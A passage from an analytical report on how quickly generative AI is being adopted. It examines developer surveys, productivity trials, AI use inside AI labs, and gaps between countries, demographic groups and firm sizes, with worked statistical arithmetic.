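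Critics also describe the money as circular, with AI firms and their suppliers paying one another. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders. Those payments inflate Microsoft's revenue, not OpenAI's. AI developers' own revenue would be circular only if their investors and suppliers were also major customers. Some may be, but even without its five largest customers, Anthropic would have had about $13.4 billion in revenue in the third quarter, nearly ten times its total revenue a year earlier.

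A harder objection to answer is that spending is concentrated in one kind of work. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the October spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service teams were second with 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June, so other uses can grow quickly too. But if most of the money comes from people who write software, revenue can rise tenfold while most offices, hospitals and shops work much as they did before. The revenue figures are therefore strong evidence against slow diffusion in software engineering, but only weak evidence about the rest of the economy.

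## Software development, the fastest adopter

Engineering teams account for most of what businesses spend on AI, so deep use should be easiest to find in software development. Developers use AI far more than other workers, and agents now write much of their code. Whether companies finish more software as a result is less certain.

### What developers report

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI in its annual survey since 2023. The share of respondents who used AI tools was 44% that year, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The last increase may be partly due to a change in the answer options. The 2025 survey split "yes" into daily, weekly, and monthly or less, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). ADTmag (2026) reports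 that 47.1% of respondents used AI daily and 17.7% weekly, which leaves about 14% who used it less often. Some of this last group might have answered "no" to a yes-or-no question. If all of them had, the 2025 figure would have been about 65%, three percentage points above 2024.

In 2026, 73% of those who used coding assistants or agents used them every day, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). This figure leaves out non-users, so the closest equivalent for 2025 is 60% (47.1 / 79), not 47%. The site's overview, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), puts the share of respondents who use AI for at least an hour a day at 80%, but this seems to be a share of daily users only. Of those, 31% used AI for four hours or more, 24% for two to four hours and 26% for one to two. Even if they all spent the least time their answer allows, the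 average would be:

0.31 × 4 + 0.24 × 2 + 0.26 × 1 = 2 hours a day

That is ten hours in a five-day week, about twice the average for Americans who use generative AI for work.

Anyone can take the Stack Overflow survey, and the company promotes it mainly on its own site, so the respondents are not a random sample. Fewer than half of the 30,903 people who responded in 2026 answered the questions about their attitude to AI. The results could be biased in either direction. People who like technology surveys may also like AI, but developers who have switched entirely to chatbots may never see the survey, and 64% of respondents visit the site less for simple questions than they used to.

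JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of more than 15,000 professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly in May–July 2026, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells programming software. It sets quotas for each region and weights its results, partly by how familiar respondents are with its products. Stack Overflow (2026) found much lower use in spring 2026, when 59% of respondents used agents at work at all and 40% of developers used them daily. Its sample included students and academic researchers, and people differ in what they call an agent.

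Epoch AI's July poll found lower use still, at 57% of American workers who designed software or computer systems. That group includes people who program only as a small part of their job, and the poll probably included no more than a few hundred of these workers. A large majority of professional developers clearly use AI, and most of them probably use it every day, but the 90% figure for weekly use of agents may be too high.

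### From autocomplete to agents

Developers have used AI in three main ways since 2021. GitHub Copilot, released as a preview in June 2021, suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, programmers could describe a problem in words and paste the answer into their code. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, first released in February 2025, read a whole project, edit its files, run the tests and try again if the tests fail.

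Most developers had started using AI of some kind by roughly September 2023, assuming use rose in a straight line from 44% in May 2023 to 62% a year later. The surveys don't separate autocomplete from chat. On the same assumption, the share using agents passed 50% around January 2026, given Stack Overflow's figures of 31% in June 2025 and 59% the next spring.

| Type of use | Counted from | More than half of developers | Time taken |
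|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI tool | Copilot preview, June 2021 | about September 2023 | a little over 2 years |
| Any AI tool | ChatGPT, November 2022 | about September 2023 | about 10 months |
| Agents, at any frequency | Claude Code, February 2025 | about January 2026 | about 11 months |
| Agents, daily (JetBrains) | Claude Code, February 2025 | by May–July 2026 | 17 months at most |

By comparison, fewer than half of American workers used generative AI for their jobs in August 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release. The time for agents would be about a year longer if counted from March 2024, when the start-up Cognition announced its agent Devin, but few developers could use Devin at first.

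A separate survey by METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, supports these dates. It covered 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. On average, they had been programming for 12 years, using AI to program for 19 months and using agents for seven months.

Developers also switch between products quickly. In January 2026, 18% of JetBrains' respondents used Claude Code at work, and by the summer 39% did. Over the same months, OpenAI's Codex rose from 3% to 16%, while Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, fell from 18% to 12%.

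### How much of the code AI writes

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier trained to recognise AI-written code instead of relying on self-reports. The researchers started with Python functions, which are small self-contained blocks of code, written by people mostly in 2018, before AI could write useful code. One language model described in English what each function did, and a second wrote a new function from the description. The classifier learned to tell the two versions apart, and the researchers then ran it on code that developers had uploaded to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.

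*Who is using AI to code?* (*Science*, 2026) estimates that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions by American contributors in December 2024, based on more than 30 million uploads by 160,097 developers. The estimate in an earlier version of the paper was 30.1%. The share jumped after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, so developers were quick to try each one.

The classifier scored 0.964 on a measure called ROC AUC. If it compares a random AI-written function with a random human one, it has a 96.4% chance of rating the AI-written one as more likely to be AI. This is not the same as labelling 96.4% of functions correctly, and modest error rates can change the estimate:

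measured share = true share × detection rate + (1 − true share) × false alarm rate

If the classifier caught 90% of AI functions and wrongly flagged 10% of human ones, an uncorrected result of 29% would mean a true share of 24%. AI code may also be harder to detect if a developer has rewritten it or if it comes from a newer model than those in the training data. The study covers only public Python projects from before the spread of agents, so its 29% is out of date as a measure of how much code AI writes now.

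JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports developers' 2026 estimates of how their code was written in the previous month. On average, agents wrote about 47% without help, developers wrote 38% with some AI assistance, and developers wrote 27% entirely by hand. These add up to 112% because respondents chose ranges such as 21–40% and JetBrains used the midpoints. Scaled to 100%, they are 42%, 34% and 24%. About 22% of developers relied on agents for more than 80% of their code, and roughly the same share wrote most of theirs by hand.

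Records of who made each change give a much smaller number. METR (2026) cites an estimate that Claude Code made about 4% of all commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub in early 2026. Claude Code normally adds a signature to its commits, but users can turn this off or save the agent's work under their own names, so counts based on signatures miss some of its code. The estimate also leaves out every other agent, and Claude Code's use at work doubled in the following months. GitHub also includes many hobby projects and automatic updates, so the 4% figure does not necessarily conflict with the 42% figure for professionals' code.

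Anthropic's Economic Index put coding at 36% of conversations with Claude in 2025. That share reflects Claude's customers more than AI use in general, since designing computer systems made up only 0.5% of the ChatGPT conversations that Bick and colleagues compared. Counting conversations also overstates coding's share of use, because coding takes more conversations per task.

### Experienced developers who were slower with AI

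Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had cut their time by about a fifth, overestimating its benefit by about 40 percentage points.

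People often cite this result against claims of large productivity gains, but it concerns tools that are now obsolete. Most of the developers used Cursor with models from early 2025, before agents were common. They also knew their projects well, so they had less to gain from help than newcomers would. The gap between what they believed and what happened remains a more useful warning, because most evidence about productivity still comes from asking people.

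METR started a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, estimates a speed-up of 6% for the whole sample and of 5% to 25% depending on the task and developer.

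METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks from the study because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand, and AI saves half an hour on seven of them and eight hours on the other three. AI then saves 27.5 of the 100 hours. If the developer submits only the first seven tasks to the trial, the measured saving will be 5% rather than 27.5%. METR therefore treats its estimate as a likely lower bound, and thinks developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. The refusals are also evidence of adoption, since developers who hardly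 used AI would be unlikely to turn down paid work to avoid going without it.

Developers themselves report much larger gains. In METR's survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The gain in value is smaller because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have done, such as building an interactive dashboard that is nice to have but not important. Epoch AI similarly says that some of Codex's own code might have been too expensive to write without AI.

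Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and its own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase on two or more measures. METR could check the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase.

Because some people refuse to work without AI, METR ran a pilot in November 2026 that gave every participant AI and varied the model (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Participants had eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. Those who used Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is a large gain between two models from the same year, but it comes from a single task with an easily measured goal, the kind of work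 that suits AI best.

### More code, but hardly more software

Trials in companies have mostly tested Copilot as an autocomplete tool. Daniotti and colleagues cite field experiments in which developers with access made 13.6% more commits and completed tasks at a 26% higher rate. Two studies of Copilot's gradual release found increases of about 6% in commits or in accepted code changes. In the *Science* version of their own study, Daniotti and colleagues estimate that AI had raised contributions by 3.6%, with the benefit going to experienced developers. All of these results predate coding agents. Most of them also count code, which isn't valuable in itself, and a developer can split the same work into five commits instead of three.

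Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed the work from the first line of code to the finished product. The two Harvard economists used records of about 700,000 workers at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The data came from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks what engineering teams do. Firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare those that had just adopted it with those that had not yet done so:

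effect of AI = change at firms that adopted − change at firms that had not

If commits rose by 25% in the first group and by 5% in the second, the method would attribute the difference of 20 percentage points to AI. This assumes that commits would have changed at the same rate in both groups without AI. Chen and Stratton argue that much of the difference in when firms adopted AI came from how long security reviews and legal approval took. But a firm that expects to grow may also complete the purchase faster.

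| Measure | After autocomplete and chat assistants | After agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% (not significant) | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Code submitted for review | +5% (not significant) | +23% |
| Tasks and projects finished | no significant change | no significant change |

For agents, the results rule out an increase of more than 12% in finished work. Chen and Stratton also found no sign that tasks got larger, judging by the time an engineer would need for them. The extra code was held up in review, where a colleague checks each change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes.

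Some arithmetic makes the result less surprising. Suppose a new feature takes ten days: four to code, three to review, and three to plan and release. If developers write code 30% faster, coding takes 3.1 days and the team finishes features 10% faster. If review also takes 20% longer, the gain shrinks to about 3%.

This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption is quicker than the organisational changes needed to benefit from it. Adoption has gone furthest in software development, and the obstacle there was other people's time, which a better model doesn't automatically provide. However, the data end in March 2026, when most developers had used agents for less than a year. Firms may since have changed how they review code, for example by having AI check routine changes. The study also found no significant effect on employment, and its estimate rules out a fall of more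 than 2.9% in total staff after firms adopted agents.

### Inside the AI companies

The heaviest known users are the people who build the models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August 2026 the median member of the company's research organisation used more than $600 worth of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay. A tenth of members used more than $7,000. Over a month of 21 working days, the median is more than $12,600, compared with $16 per employee at the median business among Ramp's customers.

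Epoch AI's estimate that this use was doubling about every month applies only to a recent burst. Its fitted trend lines allow the growth rate to change at a break point, and the estimate covers the period after the last break. Willison (2026) describes OpenAI's chart, in which the median was almost zero in February, about $50 a day in April and $150 in June. It then stayed nearly flat until late July and rose to about $600 by late August. It therefore quadrupled in two months, which is a doubling every month. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

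Growth like this can't last long. Another year of monthly doubling would take the median from $600 to about $2.5 million a day. The dollar figures don't show what the work is worth, because researchers don't pay for it themselves and OpenAI can supply the computing power at cost. OpenAI reports that its agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, but an agent may get much more or much less done in an hour than a person does. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once.

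There is some evidence that heavy use has sped up the work itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's 11-week examination of Anthropic's research. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

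If the estimate is roughly right, it supports the AI Futures Project's view that the most aggressive adopters matter more than the average one. An AI lab can build better models faster even if most software companies have gained little so far.

### Why software went first

A programmer's work is already text in a computer, so an agent can read the whole project, including the record of every earlier change, without anyone having to scan documents or explain what happened in a meeting. Much of the work can also be tested automatically. If an agent writes a function that sorts invoices by date, a test can show within seconds whether it works, and the developer can undo the change if it doesn't. Automatic tests also let AI companies train models on millions of programming problems without paying a person to grade each answer.

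The people who build AI tools are programmers, so they notice faults in a coding tool on the day they introduce them. Their customers are also unusually good at installing new software and connecting it to what they already have. In most fields, developers need no licence, and no professional body decides whether an AI system may do part of their job, although makers of aircraft and medical devices must follow strict rules about software.

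Differences within software development suggest that these features matter. Among Stack Overflow's respondents who developed with AI, 67% used it to write code in areas they knew well, but only 20% used it to release, run or repair live systems, where mistakes are harder to undo. Nearly half of respondents trusted AI when they could easily verify its output, while only 7% trusted it for many tasks that included important decisions. JetBrains found that developers who mainly use C and C++ still wrote 38% of their code by hand, more than users of any other major language. Engineers often choose these languages for operating systems and the software inside machines, where some faults are hard to find with a quick test.

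### A preview or an exception

About 1.9 million Americans work as software developers or testers, a little over 1% of all workers. Computer and mathematical occupations together make up about 3.4%. If every developer and tester used AI for half of their working hours, they would account for about 0.6 percentage points of the 5.3% of work hours that Americans spend using AI. Workers in other occupations therefore account for most of the time Americans spend using AI at work, even though most business spending on AI goes to engineering.

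Developers may simply be a few years ahead of other office workers. Accountants, analysts and lawyers also work mainly with text and numbers on a screen, and agents built for programming can handle spreadsheets and documents too. OpenAI reports that the number of individual Codex users who are not developers grew 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026, faster than the number of developers. Some work outside programming clearly suits agents, although the number of non-developers was very low at the start and OpenAI does not suggest that they all use Codex as an engineer would.

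The other reading is that software development has adopted generative AI quickly because of features most jobs lack. Code can often be tested in seconds and restored to an earlier version, and developers work mostly on screens. No quick test can show whether a contract will hold up in court or a marketing plan will work, and a lawyer can't undo wrong advice after sending it. Nurses, builders and drivers do most of their work away from a screen.

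The second reading explains more of the evidence, since even developers hold back where software loses its advantages. Under this reading, some other occupations could still adopt AI quickly. Bookkeeping has digital records and totals that must match, so bookkeepers should adopt AI sooner than litigators or nurses. Customer service, where companies can measure how many problems they solve, is already the second-largest use of AI among Ramp's customers.

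Software development is probably a better guide to what happens after other fields adopt AI than to how soon they will adopt it. Developers took up agents within about a year, but the extra code then had to wait for colleagues to check it. Offices that use AI to produce more reports, contracts or designs will also need people to check them, usually without automatic tests to catch obvious mistakes. Unless they find a faster way to check the work, they can expect at least as long a delay between using AI and finishing more work.

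## Differences between countries, groups and firm sizes

Generative AI use varies as much between countries and groups of people as it does between programmers and other workers. In spring 2026, almost three-quarters of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) used generative AI, compared with about one in seven in Thailand. American adults under 30 are almost three times as likely to use a chatbot as those aged 65 and over. Such gaps are normal for a new technology and can close within a few years or last for decades.

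### Microsoft's country figures

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter. The estimate starts from telemetry, the usage data that Microsoft's software sends to the company. Microsoft adjusts this data for each country's population, internet access, and the market shares of operating systems and devices. In simplified form, if 30% of the people Microsoft can observe use AI and 60% of the country is online, the estimate is 18% (0.30 × 0.60).

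The second-quarter figures below come from the Thai news agency อินโฟเควสท์ (2026) and IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). IT-Online gives the figures for South Africa.

| Country | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| United Kingdom | 38.9% | 42.2% | 43.7% |
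| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Japan | 19.1% | 22.5% | 24.7% |
| South Africa | 21.1% | 23.1% | |
| Thailand | | 12.4% | 13.4% |

Rich countries generally rank higher, but income doesn't explain the order within the list. In the first quarter, the United States ranked 21st, behind Spain and Hungary, and South Africa ranked two places above Japan.

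Microsoft attributes much of the recent growth in Asia to models that handle local languages better. Between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, the share of users grew by 43% in South Korea and 34% in Japan, compared with 18% worldwide. On a standard test of general knowledge, accuracy in Japanese rose from about 50% with GPT-3.5 Turbo to about 80% with GPT-4o, and the gap with English shrank from 20 points to 9. The explanation is plausible for these two countries, but the share also grew by at least 30% in Thailand, Mongolia, Iran, Laos and Turkey. The 14-language benchmark that Microsoft cites covers none of those countries' main languages.

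Microsoft's estimates are probably too low. Its estimate of 31.3% for the United States is little more than half of the 57.9% that the RPS found in the same quarter, and Microsoft's inclusion of 15- to 17-year-olds can't explain the difference. Its worldwide estimate for the second quarter, 18.8%, comes to about a billion people, but ChatGPT alone had nearly that many weekly users by July. Microsoft may miss a lot of use on phones.

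Microsoft's ranking of countries is also uncertain, so a difference of a few places means little. Microsoft put Denmark and Italy less than a percentage point apart in the second half of 2025. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found a much wider gap in its 2025 survey of people aged 16 to 74, in which about 48% of Danes and 20% of Italians said they had used generative AI in the previous three months.

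The figures for poor countries are the least reliable. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft gives countries with too little data the average for their region, so several countries in sub-Saharan Africa have identical values. It also says that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, yet Russia and Iran are on Microsoft's list of the 15 fastest-growing countries.

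### Claude use per person

Anthropic's Economic Index compares countries by how much they use Claude:

usage index = country's share of all Claude use / country's share of the working-age population

Anthropic's September 2025 report gives each country an index of Claude use, where 1 means the country uses Claude as much as its population would predict. The index was about 7 for Israel, 4.6 for Singapore, 3.6 for the United States, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. A country with 1% higher GDP per person had, on average, 0.7% more Claude use per person. At that rate, a country with ten times the GDP per person of another would use Claude about five times as much per person (10^0.7).

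The index combines the number of users with how much each one uses Claude, and it reflects who chooses Claude, which is especially popular with programmers. The share of people using AI was more than twice as high in Singapore as in the United States in Microsoft's data, but Claude use per person was only about a quarter higher. Neither company's data is reliable enough to rank countries, but both show much heavier use in rich countries than in poor ones.

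### Is the gap between rich and poor countries widening?

Microsoft groups countries into a Global North of rich industrial countries and a Global South that covers most of Africa and Latin America and parts of Asia. The last column in this table is the North's share divided by the South's.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
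| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) described a widening divide, and the company's next report said adoption was growing more than twice as fast in the North, which is true in percentage points. Relative to each group's starting level, adoption grew by 11% in the North and 9% in the South in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter it grew slightly faster in the South, by 5.2% against 4.7%. The ratio between the two groups' adoption rates has hardly changed in more than a year.

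OpenAI's figures look better for poor countries. Its September 2025 study of ChatGPT users reported that by May 2025, growth in the lowest-income countries was more than four times as fast as in the highest-income ones. At that rate, the ratio of ChatGPT use in rich countries to use in poor ones must have been falling, though fast proportional growth is easier from a low base. Microsoft's estimates cover more products but depend on more assumptions.

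Internet access accounts for much of the gap. About 90% of people in the North are online, compared with 66% in the South. Dividing the first-quarter figures by these shares shows that about 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South use AI, which lowers the ratio from 1.79 to 1.3. Part of this link between internet access and the gap comes from Microsoft's method, which uses internet access to calculate the estimates.

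Although people in the South are less likely to use generative AI, most of its users live there. The world average of 18.8% implies that about 79% of working-age people are in the South, so the South has this share of all users:

(0.79 × 16.2) / 18.8 = 68%

### Age, income, education and sex

Within the United States, age and income matter most. Gottfried and colleagues report these shares of adults who used chatbots in February 2026:

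| Group | Use chatbots |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 29 | 66% |
| Aged 30 to 49 | 61% |
| Aged 50 to 64 | 42% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% |
| Lower income | 41% |
| Middle income | 49% |
| Upper income | 66% |
| Men | 50% |
| Women | 47% |

Use was also higher among Asian adults (70%) than among White, Black or Hispanic adults (46 to 49%). The difference remained after Pew accounted for age, sex, income and education, although its Asian sample included only English speakers.

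Some of these gaps are closing. People in their 30s and 40s have nearly caught up with those under 30. Men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to use chatbots in 2024, but Pew now treats their usage rates as equal. In OpenAI's study, the share of ChatGPT users with typically female names rose from 37% in January 2024 to about half by mid-2025.

A change in Pew's survey may partly explain why men are no longer more likely than women to use chatbots. Until 2026, Pew asked about chatbot use only among people who said they had heard of chatbots, and even now 15% of women say they have heard nothing about them, compared with 10% of men. If some of these people do use a chatbot, the old method missed more women than men. Men still use chatbots more often, with 27% using one daily compared with 20% of women.

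Using the 2024 RPS surveys, Bick and colleagues found that about 40% of workers with a degree used generative AI for their jobs, twice the share among those without one. The split for computers in 1984 was almost the same. Workers under 50 were more likely than older workers to use each technology. Use of both rose with earnings up to about the 80th percentile and then fell.

The largest difference between computer and generative AI adoption is in the gap between men and women. In 1984 women were 6 percentage points more likely than men to use a computer at work, mainly because so many secretaries had one. In 2024 men were 7.5 percentage points more likely than women to use generative AI. Secretaries and other office workers were among the first to adopt computers, but they use generative AI less than would be expected from their tasks.

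Generative AI adoption was highest in computer and mathematical jobs (43%), management (42%), and business and finance (41%). The correlation between computer use in 1984 and generative AI use in 2024 was 0.71 across industries and 0.66 across occupations, so early computer use accounts for less than half of the variation between occupations (0.66² = 0.44). Bick and colleagues call the early patterns of the two technologies very similar, which is fair for age and education but less so for occupation.

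These breakdowns also predate the correction for question order, so they overstate the gap between workers with and without a degree if those without one were more likely to skip the questions.

After accounting for occupation, industry, education and demographics, workers who used generative AI earned about 23% more per week than those who didn't, the same difference as for computer users in 1984. Those who used it every workday earned 40% more than non-users. These differences don't show that the technology raises pay. Economists mistakenly drew that conclusion about computers, but in 1997 John DiNardo and Jörn-Steffen Pischke found that German workers who used pencils at work earned a similar premium, presumably because pencils were common in well-paid jobs.

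Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked a survey of 18,000 workers in 11 occupations in Denmark to official records. They found that ChatGPT users were already earning slightly more than non-users before ChatGPT was released. Women in the survey were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work.

The history of the PC gives little reason to expect the gaps in generative AI use between jobs to close soon. Bick and colleagues found that early differences in computer use between occupations and industries persisted for several decades, even as use rose in all of them.

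### Large and small firms

Official surveys find larger gaps between firms than between people. Eurostat reports that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The share ranged from 42% in Denmark to about 5% in Romania. Most of the poorer members in eastern Europe were near the bottom. The OECD also put the average across its mostly rich member countries at about 20%. Both figures include older kinds of AI.

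| EU firms by number of employees | 2024 | 2025 | Increase in points | Proportional increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 49 | 11% | 17% | 6 | about 50% |
| 50 to 249 | 21% | 30% | 9 | about 45% |
| 250 or more | 41% | 55% | 14 | about 35% |

As with countries, whether small firms are catching up depends on the measure. Large firms' lead in AI use grew in percentage points, but the ratio of their adoption rate to that of small firms fell from 3.7 to 3.2. In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of US firms with at least 250 employees that used AI rose from about 30% to 41% between February and October 2026. The share of all firms, nearly all of them small, rose from around 18% to 25%. Both shares grew by somewhat more than a third, so small US firms kept pace proportionally but did not catch up.

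Firm-level adoption rates exaggerate how far workers at small firms lag behind those at large ones, because a large company can count as an adopter even if only a few of its employees use the technology. In early 2026, 53% of Americans at workplaces with more than 250 people used generative AI, compared with about 43% of all workers in the RPS. That ratio of 1.2 is much lower than the ratio of about 3 between the adoption rates of large and small EU firms.

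Census Bureau economists reported in 2024 that AI use was highest among the youngest US firms. When they weighted firms by employment, use was higher among the youngest and oldest firms than among those in between, probably because many old firms are very large. Industry matters at least as much as size. In the EU in 2024, almost half of information and communication businesses used AI, compared with 6% in construction.

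### Early arrival and light use

The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how 25 technologies, from steamships to the internet, spread between countries over two centuries. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), they separate two reasons why a country might use less of a technology than another:

- The adoption lag is the number of years between the invention of a technology and its first use in the country.
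- The intensity of use is how much of the technology the country eventually uses, after allowing for the size of its economy.

On a graph of use over time, a longer lag moves a country's curve to the right, and lower intensity moves it down. Suppose one country gets its first telephones in 1880 and another in 1920. If the second country has as many telephones as the first had 40 years earlier, they differ only in lag. If it has only a quarter as many for an economy of the same size, they also differ in intensity.

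Comin and Mestieri found that adoption lags had converged across countries. The average lag was about half a century for the telephone and electricity, around 14 years for the PC and less than ten for the internet, and it fell most in poor countries. Over the same two centuries, however, poor countries used new technologies less and less relative to rich ones. In an earlier version of the paper, the two trends together accounted for about 80% of the growth in the income gap between rich and poor countries since 1820.

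Generative AI continues the first trend. People in most countries could open ChatGPT within months of its release, so the adoption lag was close to zero except where OpenAI or a government blocked access. The second trend is harder to test because Comin and Mestieri's measure of intensity depends on both the number of users and how much they use a technology, and Microsoft's figures capture only part of this.

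The gap between rich and poor countries in the share of people who use generative AI is unusually small. In 2005, ten years after the internet opened to commercial traffic, about 51% of people in developed countries were online, compared with 8% in developing ones, a ratio of more than 6. For generative AI, the ratio is 1.8 after less than four years. Generative AI had the advantage that people could use it on networks and phones that had taken decades to reach poor countries.

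The gap in amount of use is much wider. Americans used Claude about 13 times as much per working-age person as Indians did (3.6 / 0.27). Claude is an extreme case because programmers use it heavily and its best versions cost money, but the contrast fits Comin and Mestieri's pattern of early arrival followed by light use. It is too soon to say whether this gap will be wider than for earlier technologies, because Comin and Mestieri measure the level of use a country reaches in the long run.

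### What an ordinary S-curve predicts

A growing gap in percentage points doesn't by itself mean that poor countries or small firms are being left behind. If two groups follow the same S-curve a few years apart, the gap between them widens while the leaders are on the steep part and narrows later. The number of users for each non-user gives a better test. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, this number grows at a constant rate:

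users / non-users = e^(r(t − t₀))

If two groups follow the same logistic curve at different times, their ratios of users to non-users should grow by the same factor over the same period. From the first half of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, the ratio rose by 36% in the Global North (from 0.297 to 0.404) and by 28% in the South (from 0.151 to 0.193), which makes the South's growth rate about four-fifths of the North's. By the same calculation, the ratio grew almost nine-tenths as fast among small EU firms as among large ones. The South and small EU firms therefore seem to have started later and grown slightly more slowly, not stalled. Errors in Microsoft's estimates could easily account for the difference in growth rates between North and South.

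The gaps within rich countries are to be expected with any S-curve. Young, educated and well-paid people also took up the PC first, and their early enthusiasm for generative AI is weak evidence of how soon everyone else will follow. If differences between occupations last as long as they did for computers, Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale of decades will look reasonable for much of the workforce.

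The spread to poorer countries is more unusual, because few earlier technologies had most of their users outside the rich world within four years of their first mass-market product. This is evidence against the idea that access spreads slowly, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim this, and they would expect the light use in poor countries. At the pace of the past year, the South will take about four and a half years to reach the North's current share of users. Matching the North's use per person would probably take much longer, because that also depends on reliable electricity, digital skills and the number of jobs done at a computer.

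## Whether adoption levelled off or sped up in 2025 and 2026

Projections like these assume that use will keep growing at its recent pace. In autumn 2025, several news outlets reported that AI use in American workplaces had begun to fall. In August 2026, the RPS showed that the share of workers who used generative AI had dropped by almost five percentage points. Other surveys showed continued growth over the same months.

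### The fall among large firms

In September 2025 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, published *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*, a chart of the Census Bureau's BTOS results by firm size. It pointed to a decline among firms with more than 250 employees. Their rate fell from a peak of 14% earlier that year to 12% by late summer, according to Fortune (2025). In November, The Economist weighted the Bureau's figures by employment and estimated that AI use had fallen by a percentage point, to 11%.

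Some details changed as the story spread. Fortune gave 3.7% as the rate for large firms in September 2023, but that was the rate for firms of all sizes. Wilkins, in *The Number of People Using AI at Work Is Suddenly Falling*, presented The Economist's 11% as a figure for large companies, and the headline referred to people although the Bureau had surveyed firms. Wilkins also reported that "no" answers from the largest firms had risen from 62.4% in February to 68.6%. That increase is about three times the fall in "yes" answers on Slok's chart, so much of it probably came from firms that had previously answered "do not know" and had not necessarily stopped using AI.

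The BTOS is large, but few of its respondents are large firms. In late 2025 the Bureau received about 20,000 responses per survey, and Allen shows that only 2.2% came from firms with at least 250 employees. That is about 440 firms. Slok's chart averaged six surveys, or roughly 2,640 responses. For a simple random sample, the standard error of a share p based on n responses is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

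This gives standard errors of 0.7 points for the 14% and 0.6 points for the 12%. The standard error of the difference is √(0.7² + 0.6²), or 0.9 points, so chance alone would produce a gap of 1.8 points or less about 19 times in 20. The two-point fall was barely larger than that, so the evidence for a real fall was borderline. Chance had probably also pushed up the starting figure, the highest on the chart, which weakens the evidence. But many of the same firms answered in both periods, which makes a real change easier to detect.

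Allen found that the share of all firms using AI rose 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year to September 2025, although growth slowed in the second quarter. The share in finance more than doubled. The national share mostly reflects small businesses, while The Economist's employment-weighted estimate mostly reflects large employers, so one could rise while the other fell.

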